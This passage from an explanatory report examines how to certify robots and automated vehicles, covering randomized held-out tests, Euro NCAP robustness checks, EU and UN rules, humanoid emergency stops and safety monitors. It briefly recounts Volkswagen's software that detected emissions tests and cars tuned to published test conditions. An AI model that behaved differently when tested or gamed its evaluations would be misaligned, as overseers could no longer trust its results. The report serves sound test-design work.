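For c = 1% and β = 5%, the intervals are about 1.65 times as wide as γ. But the derivation in effect counts two estimates as agreeing whenever they are less than one interval width apart, although a boundary can lie between them. If the errors follow a bell curve with a margin of exactly γ, two laboratories would agree only about 73% of the time, even with a randomly placed boundary. Actual agreement may be better, because the method's cautious stopping rule often makes the estimates more precise than γ. Weng and colleagues report that their method resolved the inconsistency in their examples, but a standards body should check the stated 95% by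 simulation before relying on it.

### Random scenes from a published range

A certifier who needs only a verdict needs far fewer trials, because the only boundary is the one between pass and fail. Suppose a robot passes if it fails in no more than 15 of 300 scenes, and each laboratory draws its own scenes at random from the same published range.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing | Chance that two laboratories agree |
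|---|---|---|
| 2% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 57% | 51% |
| 10% | Under 1% | Over 99% |

The laboratories almost always agree about robots that are clearly good or clearly bad, even though their tests may share no scenes. Their verdicts often differ only for robots close to the limit. A standard can therefore publish the rules for generating scenes and keep the scenes themselves undisclosed without making the verdict arbitrary.

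Makers can still train for such a test, but they have to prepare for the whole range instead of one course. If the range is too varied to memorize, a robot that passes has, by definition, general competence within that range. Whether this competence is useful depends on how well the range matches the places where people will use the robot.

In simulation, a certifier can also let others repeat the exact test. After the maker submits the final software, the certifier draws a random number in public, and a program uses it to generate the scenes. The certifier publishes the number after the test so that anyone with the program can recreate the scenes and check the result. The next robot gets a new number, because makers can practice on published scenes, just as they can on a reused holdout set.

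Physical tests are harder to randomize fairly because laboratories can run fewer scenes, so luck matters more. If a tenth of all scenes are difficult, a random draw of 20 contains no difficult scenes about 12% of the time and four or more about 13% of the time, so one maker could get a much easier test than another. Testers can prevent this by giving every robot 18 ordinary scenes and two difficult ones, drawn at random within each group. They would then need a good way to judge difficulty, ideally one that does not depend on how a particular maker's robot works.

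### Whether cars depend on their published tests

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and fully activated the emissions controls only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

Even without any such trick, a car's automatic braking can depend on the conditions of a published test because engineers kept adjusting it until it did well on that test. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety stars, investigated this before changing its tests in 2026. Palao, Schram and colleagues report in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that makers can optimize systems for a narrow set of test conditions without making them as reliable outside it.

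In one study, researchers tested four vehicles on 20 variations of two standard scenes, one with a crossing pedestrian and one with a stationary car. They added speed bumps and traffic cones, changed the pedestrian's clothes and made the test car weave slightly within its lane. They also observed the effects of partly hidden pedestrians and of a parked car beside a cyclist's route. Some systems that scored high in the original scenes did much worse after such changes. Moderate changes in speed or point of impact usually did little harm to performance unless they left the car less time to react.

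This is good evidence that a high score in a fixed scene can overstate how well a car handles similar ones. It is weaker evidence that tuning caused the difference, because the results are qualitative and a street with more objects may simply be harder. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues likewise report in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* that performance falls as test scenes become more realistic, which either tuning or harder scenes could explain.

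Testers could choose new conditions between published ones to help tell whether a car fails because a test is harder or because the car depends on something about the published conditions. Suppose a car avoids a pedestrian dummy at 40 and 50 km/h, the two published speeds, but repeatedly hits it at 45 km/h. Since 45 km/h should be easier than 50, difficulty is an unlikely explanation, and the car probably depends on the published conditions. A car that does well at all three speeds but fails after testers add cones may have a more general problem with cluttered roads.

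### Euro NCAP's random checks

Under Euro NCAP's new procedure, carmakers know the possible tests but can't predict exactly which ones will be run. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) sets out a grid of conditions for each type of crash, such as combinations of the car's speed and the point of impact. The carmaker predicts the result in each cell, either from simulations or on its own authority. The laboratory then checks a few randomly selected cells. The selection "is made by Euro NCAP and executed by the test laboratory."

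The maker knows the whole grid in advance, but it has to commit to its predictions before the tests are selected, because the selection follows the distribution of those predictions. The main part of the grid has three to five tests per scene, and a part with more demanding conditions has two. Palao and colleagues report that the old procedure had four test cases for rear-end crashes with a braking car ahead. The new one has eleven speed combinations and seven points of impact.

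Random checks can verify many predictions with few tests. Suppose a maker's predictions are too optimistic in 10% of cells. Three random tests have a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of finding at least one such cell, while 60 tests spread over 20 types of crash have a chance of more than 99%. A maker that generally exaggerates can therefore expect to be caught, but a weakness in one type of crash may go undetected.

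If a car does worse than predicted in a basic test, the maker can pay for two more runs, and the car passes the check if both succeed. A car that performs as predicted with probability p in each run then passes with probability

p + (1 − p) × p².

For p = 80%, this is about 93%. The retest protects makers from an unlucky run, but it also makes an unreliable system look more consistent than it is.

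Euro NCAP also adds what it calls robustness layers, small changes to the standard scene. It picks one at random for each type of crash from those that the maker says its car can handle, and applies it to all tests in the main part of the grid. Some of the changes are:

| What changes | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| Speed of a crossing pedestrian | 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower |
| Pedestrian's starting point | 25% closer to the point of impact |
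| Direction of a crossing pedestrian | Turned by 10° one way or 20° the other |
| Driving before the crash | A person drives instead of a robot, without watching the target |

In most of these perturbation tests, the car has to do at least as well as it did without the change. If it fails, it loses the points for that change, and the laboratory repeats the test without the change.

The procedure gives much less independent evidence about what cars can recognize. When a pedestrian crosses from the near side, a car can earn points for handling ten kinds of change to the scenario. The laboratory routinely tests only one, chosen from up to four that concern speed, position, direction and the driver. For the other six, including bad weather and the pedestrian's appearance, Euro NCAP relies mainly on the maker's own data. Reflective clothing, which kept two cars from braking in the IIHS tests,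 belongs to this second group. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the program is not fully independent in this respect and call the arrangement transitional.

Euro NCAP can request track tests for a few of these changes, such as objects beside the road, but the test layouts are public. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists nine arrangements for a pedestrian crossing from the near side. In one, a street light 23 cm thick stands 1 to 1.5 m from the pedestrian's path, and others use parked bicycles, bollards or a trash bin. Carmakers don't know which arrangement Euro NCAP will pick, so they can't rely on tuning a car to a single scene, but they can still practice and tune for all nine.

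Carmakers also have only a modest incentive to prepare for the changes. About 80% of the score for frontal and lane-departure crashes comes from the main part of the grid, 10% from the more demanding part and 10% from robustness. A car that handles all the standard conditions but none of the others could still score about 80%. Palao and colleagues concede that a car can earn a moderate or good rating with limited robustness, and they expect robustness to carry more weight in future versions. Buyers can learn more about how a car copes with change from its robustness score than from its star rating.

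The changes are at least based on real accidents. Petersson and colleagues, whose project helped Euro NCAP design them, studied crash records, reconstructions and images from cars' cameras to see what surrounded pedestrians just before they were hit. Depending on the data, 52% to 69% of car-to-pedestrian crashes and 63% to 82% of deaths occurred when the car and the pedestrian crossed paths while both were moving straight ahead, which supports using crossing scenes in the tests. However, the researchers did not randomly select the cases they studied in detail, so those cases can help testers choose which objects to include but not how often each should appear.

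### Approval rules for automated vehicles

Euro NCAP ratings inform buyers, but a manufacturer must meet approval rules to sell a vehicle. The EU has allowed driverless vehicles for specific uses since 2022, through a scheme for small production runs, according to Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019* (2026). Regulation 2022/1426 sets the procedures and technical specifications for approving their driving systems.

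The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended that regulation in March to add requirements and safety validation for automated valet parking. According to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*, the technology can now move "from niche pilots to mass-market type approval." Parking garages are a much narrower operating domain than city streets, so testers can cover more of the possible conditions. But approval for large-scale sale makes the choice of garages more important, because a car that parks perfectly in the manufacturer's own garage may depend on that garage's markings or lighting. An approval body could test for this by choosing garages at random after the manufacturer has submitted the software.

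The UN rules on automated driving rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in use "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria," according to the co-chair of the group that drafted them. The co-chair said this in March, three months before the final vote, as recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

This largely avoids the problem of a published course, because there is no single course to train for. But manufacturers run the required simulations and trials themselves, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If a manufacturer's engineers also choose the scenes, they can know them in advance, and even an honest manufacturer may keep adjusting the software until it handles all of them.

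UN News (2026) reports that the rules require outsiders to audit the manufacturer's safety management and test environments, including simulators, to meet strict credibility criteria. Simulators need to be credible, but that doesn't ensure that the test scenarios were kept out of training. A policy can perform well in a very accurate simulation of a street because its developers trained it on that street.

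Giving up fixed pass marks also makes decisions harder to repeat. Two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the evidence is enough. An authority can reduce this risk by publishing the reasons for its decisions and adding a few random tests of its own. Even 20 scenes that the manufacturer has never seen would be a useful check on a claim of very high reliability, because several failures would be extremely unlikely if the claim were true.

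Monitoring robots after deployment can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. The international motoring federation FIA argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that "the true test of these systems will come from operational experience." This is true of very rare harms, which no affordable test can measure. But foreseeable conditions, such as a closed lane or a stopped school bus, should still be tested before vehicles are used on public roads, where other people bear the risk of the first failure.

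To find out how much of a manufacturer's evidence concerns unfamiliar conditions, an auditor can ask for a record of every test scene that shows who chose it, when the developers first saw it, and which software version they had frozen by then. If the developers could see every scene while they were still changing the software, even millions of simulated miles would not include a held-out test.

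## Certifying limits on the robot instead of its general competence

Even a test with no familiar scenes supports claims only about the range it samples. An alternative is to certify a simpler layer that limits the harm the robot can do, without proving that the policy is generally competent. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right," such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. On the warehouse robot, this layer could be a laser scanner that stops the wheels whenever anything comes too close. The scanner would stop the robot for a visitor in a dark coat even if the policy still depended on yellow vests.

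### How the limits work

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, relies heavily on safety functions, which detect a hazard, such as a person crossing a line, and respond with a fixed action, such as a stop. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the 2025 revision makes the requirements for these functions more explicit and incorporates a separate document on robots that share space with workers.

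A protective stop works only if the machine comes to rest before the person reaches it. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give the standard formula for the minimum distance between the hazard and the line where sensors detect a person:

S = K × T + C.

K is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 m/s for walking. T is the time from detection to standstill, and C allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it reacts. If a machine stops within half a second and C is 0.1 m, the sensor must be at least 0.9 m away. The formula doesn't depend on why the machine was moving, so the distance is valid whatever the policy has learned, as long as the stop works and T is correct.

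In speed and separation monitoring, the robot applies the same reasoning continuously as it and the people around it move. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it below the threshold of pain. If part of the body acts like a spring of stiffness k, a permitted force F limits the speed of impact to

v = F / √(μ × k), where 1/μ = 1/(mass of the body part) + 1/(moving mass of the robot).

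Suppose the permitted force on a person's chest is 280 N, the chest's stiffness is 25,000 N/m, and the moving masses are 40 kg for the person and 10 kg for the robot arm. The arm may then move at up to 0.63 m/s. A separate speed limiter can enforce this limit whatever the policy commands.

Engineers can also use component data to calculate how often such a layer will fail. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency stop in which a safety computer opens two switches to cut the power. Adding the rates for the button, the computer and the switches gives about 7.4 dangerous failures per billion hours. Proving this rate through operation alone would take about 400 million hours without a failure, by the 3/n rule.

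But the layer covers only harms that engineers can express as speeds, forces or distances. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* gives the example of hot water, which a robot may safely pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Both movements can have the same speed and force, so preventing the injury still depends on the robot's competence at the task.

### When a stop makes the robot fall

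Cutting the power can topple a walking humanoid, and locking its joints doesn't reliably keep it upright. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) warn that designers must assume a locked pose is unstable.

The average humanoid in their survey is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. If its center of mass is halfway up, a fall releases about 530 joules, over 300 times the impact energy permitted for the arm in the example above. Only part of that energy would reach someone underneath, but a limit on arm speed doesn't address the danger of a fall. Prather and Keller call the appropriate contact limits for humanoids "completely unknown."

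Ding and colleagues studied how much of a humanoid's emergency stop can be certified with existing methods. They had a Unitree G1 carry small cubes in a 3 m by 1.5 m workspace with a light curtain across the open side. When something breaks the light beams, a safety computer sends a wireless command, and the robot's own balancing policy brings it to a standstill.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects an intrusion | 11 ms |
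| Safety computer receives and processes the signal | 19–50 ms |
| Wireless command arrives | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms before the connection times out |
| Robot's computer handles the command | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, assuming a normal wireless delay. With the full 192 ms wireless delay, the total is about 1.27 seconds, long enough for a person to walk 2 m. That distance is more than the shorter side of the workspace, even before adding C or any distance the robot moves toward the person.

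Established methods can assess the equipment outside the robot, which accounts for about a fifth of the 1.27 seconds. The rest depends on the robot's ordinary onboard computer and its balancing policy, and nobody has established a failure rate for either. In 12 trials, the researchers cut communication in four ways, and the G1 reached a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds each time. Twelve successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

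An abrupt stop can make the robot fall, so a faster stop isn't always safer. If one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before stopping. Stopping is therefore a skill, and a robot may have only scripted competence at it. For example, it may be able to stop on the laboratory's floor but not on a wet one. A certifier could test this by triggering stops at random moments in the robot's step, on floors the developer did not choose.

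Some protections work even if the robot falls. Prather and Keller mention air bags, overhead supports and a clear zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, extended in the robot's direction of travel. A fence far enough away to contain a fall also protects people without relying on the policy, but the robot then can't work beside them.

### ISO 25785-1

Existing standards leave a gap for balancing robots. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO said that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 25785-1 should fill this gap for industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels.

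ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the planned standard to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A certificate under this standard would therefore not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots, and its revised edition has reached the final draft, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*.

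ISO lists 25785-1 as a committee draft under consultation, so national bodies still have to comment and vote on later versions. It was still unpublished in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). Novanta, a supplier that is helping to draft it, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would put publication in mid-2028, about 18 months after the EU's new machinery rules take effect.

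Agility Robotics, another participant in the drafting, learned about falls from its own robot, Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* explains that it once connected Digit to an external safety controller, and the robot would fall if communication failed. The company then put a safety computer on board and had Digit come to a controlled stop before the power went off. It did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, so it kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

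Prather and Keller argue that designers of balancing robots cannot eliminate the danger of falls, only reduce it and assess what remains. They also argue that failures per hour are a poor measure, because a robot can fall even when every component works. They recommend measuring success rates in defined tests instead, which still leaves the problem of choosing tests that represent real use.

On 2 December 2026, Xinhua reported that China's industry ministry would seek comments on plans for mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one on mechanical safety. These are plans to write standards, so it is too early to judge how those standards will treat falls.

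### Protective layers that have to recognize people

Barriers make humanoids much less useful, and Agility designed its newest model, Digit 5, to work without them. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect nearby people, and stops or sits if necessary to avoid a collision. Sitting lowers the robot's center of mass, so it has a shorter distance to fall. But if the detector learned from examples, it may also have learned shortcuts, such as recognizing people by their yellow vests.

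Two layers protect people much better than one only if they fail in different situations:

rate of unsafe encounters = P(policy fails) × P(protective layer fails, given that the policy fails).

The vest-dependent policy in the earlier example failed in about 1.9% of encounters. If the protective layer is a laser scanner that fails once in 10,000 encounters regardless of clothing, the robot fails to stop in about two encounters per million. If the layer is instead a camera network trained on the same images, it might miss half of the people the policy misses. The robot would then fail to stop in almost 1% of encounters, about 5,000 times as often as with the scanner.

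The detector's average accuracy doesn't show whether it catches the people whom the policy fails to recognize. A certifier needs to test it on those people, including people in unusual postures or clothes, such as clothing with the reflective strips used in IIHS's car tests.

Existing standards offer little help in setting a pass mark. Prather and Keller write that the requirements for robots to identify nearby people are "not even close to defining a target success rate." Agility acknowledges that developers need to measure how often safety-related AI fails and keep monitoring it in use. Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. But earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of how well Digit 5 detects people.

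In *Rethinking robotic safety*, Sharif (2026) proposes replacing fixed fences with a software boundary that expands and contracts as people and robots move. Sharif, who founded the robot-safety company 3Laws, also prefers several cheaper sensors of different types to expensive certified ones. Using different types can help because clothing that confuses a camera may not affect a laser scanner. But the software boundary protects people only if the sensors detect them, so a certifier would have to test the sensors for weaknesses they share.

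### Monitors that predict whether a stop will work

A monitor can watch for conditions the robot can't handle, then hand over control or stop the robot. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to estimate whether a Unitree G1 could stop safely at any given moment (*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*).

The robot's task was to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another place and release it. The researchers recorded the robot's states and replayed them in a simulator, where they triggered an emergency stop from each one. A stop succeeded if the robot reached a standing pose without falling or hitting anything. They then trained a neural network to predict whether a stop would succeed. In later rounds, they added more examples from the parts of the task where the network's predictions were worst.

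| Test | Unsafe states missed | False alarms in safe states |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, strictest setting | 0.6% | 38% |
| Simulation, intermediate setting | 6% | 6% |
| Simulation, most permissive setting | 18% | 1% |
| States recorded on the real robot | 6% | 30% |

The last row covers five runs the monitor had not seen. But the researchers decided which states were unsafe by simulating the stops, so the figures measure how well the monitor predicts the simulator's results, not how often the real robot would fall. A robot that halted at every false alarm would also get little work done, which would tempt its operators to choose a more permissive setting.

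The monitor was less reliable on unfamiliar floors. In a separate simulated test, raising the friction beyond the usual range increased the share of unsafe states it missed from 11% to 25%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the robot's feet gripped the floor so firmly that sudden braking tipped it over, a kind of failure that was new to the monitor. A monitor meant to compensate for a robot's scripted competence can therefore also fail outside familiar conditions.

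Most of the unsafe stops in this task were collisions rather than falls. The robot's feet stayed still, but its upper body hit something as it moved into the standing pose, because the stopping policy ignores the surroundings. The same movement could strike a worker leaning over the cart, so emergency-stop tests should include dummies placed within arm's reach to represent people.

Detecting more than 99% of unsafe states is not convincing evidence that a monitor satisfies Safety Integrity Level 2, a widely used reliability grade, although Sun and colleagues claim this for theirs. That rate can meet the numerical target for a function the robot rarely needs, but their monitor runs constantly, and the target for continuous functions is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The result also comes from simulation, at the setting with 38% false alarms. Ding and colleagues, three of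 whom helped develop the monitor, later wrote that such a tool does not by itself provide a certifiable argument.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A maker that relies on several imperfect protections has to explain why they are sufficient together. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for this purpose should address. It does not prescribe particular tests or pass marks. Instead, it asks for claims, arguments and evidence, an independent assessment, and measurements in use that could show a claim to be false. Part of the warehouse robot's safety case might look like this:

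| Claim | Evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it reaches a person | Stopping times, scanner tests and component failure rates | A stop that takes longer than the calculation assumed |
| The policy seldom needs the scanner | Held-out tests in randomly chosen warehouses | More scanner stops at a new site |
| The site is inside the operating domain | A survey of floors, lighting and visitors | A floor type missing from the survey |

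The scanner's log is particularly useful evidence about general competence, because each time the scanner has to stop the robot for a person, the policy has made a mistake without anyone getting hurt. If these stops are ten times as common per encounter in a second warehouse as in the first, the policy probably depends on something in the first building.

Critics object that people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the critical dangers, partly because they assumed it was safe anyway. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has also warned of confirmation bias and recommends that analysts try to show a system is unsafe. For the warehouse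 robot, someone other than the maker could look for people whom both the policy and the scanner miss.

### Software updates and the EU Machinery Regulation

When a policy changes, the maker needs new evidence for every part of the safety case that depends on it. If the warehouse robot's scanner, brakes and speed limiter are fully separate from the policy, the maker can retrain it without repeating every test encounter with a person. The maker still has to check that the new software cannot bypass those protections and that the robot's speed and load stay within the tested limits. Avoiding the repeat tests is a major advantage of certifying limits, since developers may update a policy many times a year.

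A humanoid that relies on its policy to stop does not have this advantage. If an update lengthens its worst stopping time from 1.0 to 1.3 seconds, the required separation grows by 1.6 × 0.3, or about half a meter. The certifier would have to repeat the stopping tests rather than rely on an old record of clean stops. An updated person detector also needs a new held-out test, because an update can have side effects, as it did with Waymo's cars and school buses.

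A certificate could prevent disputes by listing the changes the maker may make without a new assessment. For example, it could allow new routes and tasks but require a review of any change to how the robot balances, brakes or detects people.

The EU Machinery Regulation combines third-party assessment of self-learning safety components with limits on the machine itself. From 20 January 2027, makers of machines with self-evolving behavior must ensure that:

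- the machine does not act beyond its defined task and movement space;
- people can correct the machine at any time to keep it safe;
- the machine can record data about safety-related decisions, which the maker must keep for a year.

The first requirement suits the warehouse robot, because engineers can enforce a movement space without knowing what the policy has learned. For a humanoid, the movement space would have to allow for where the robot might fall.

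A maker could argue that many robot policies are not "self-evolving", because they learn during development and then stay fixed until the next update. But a fixed network can still have learned the wrong cue, so a certifier has the same reason to test it as a network that keeps learning. A humanoid's balancing policy may also count as part of a safety function, because the robot cannot stop safely without it.

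The regulation treats some changes after sale as "substantial modifications," and whoever makes one takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. The definition includes digital changes, but only if the manufacturer did not plan them, they create a new hazard or increase a risk, and they call for significant new protective measures. A manufacturer's planned update may fall outside it. But if an outside body has approved the design, the manufacturer must tell that body about changes that could affect compliance. The regulation also requires a log of safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload, which would let investigators check whether failures began with a particular update.
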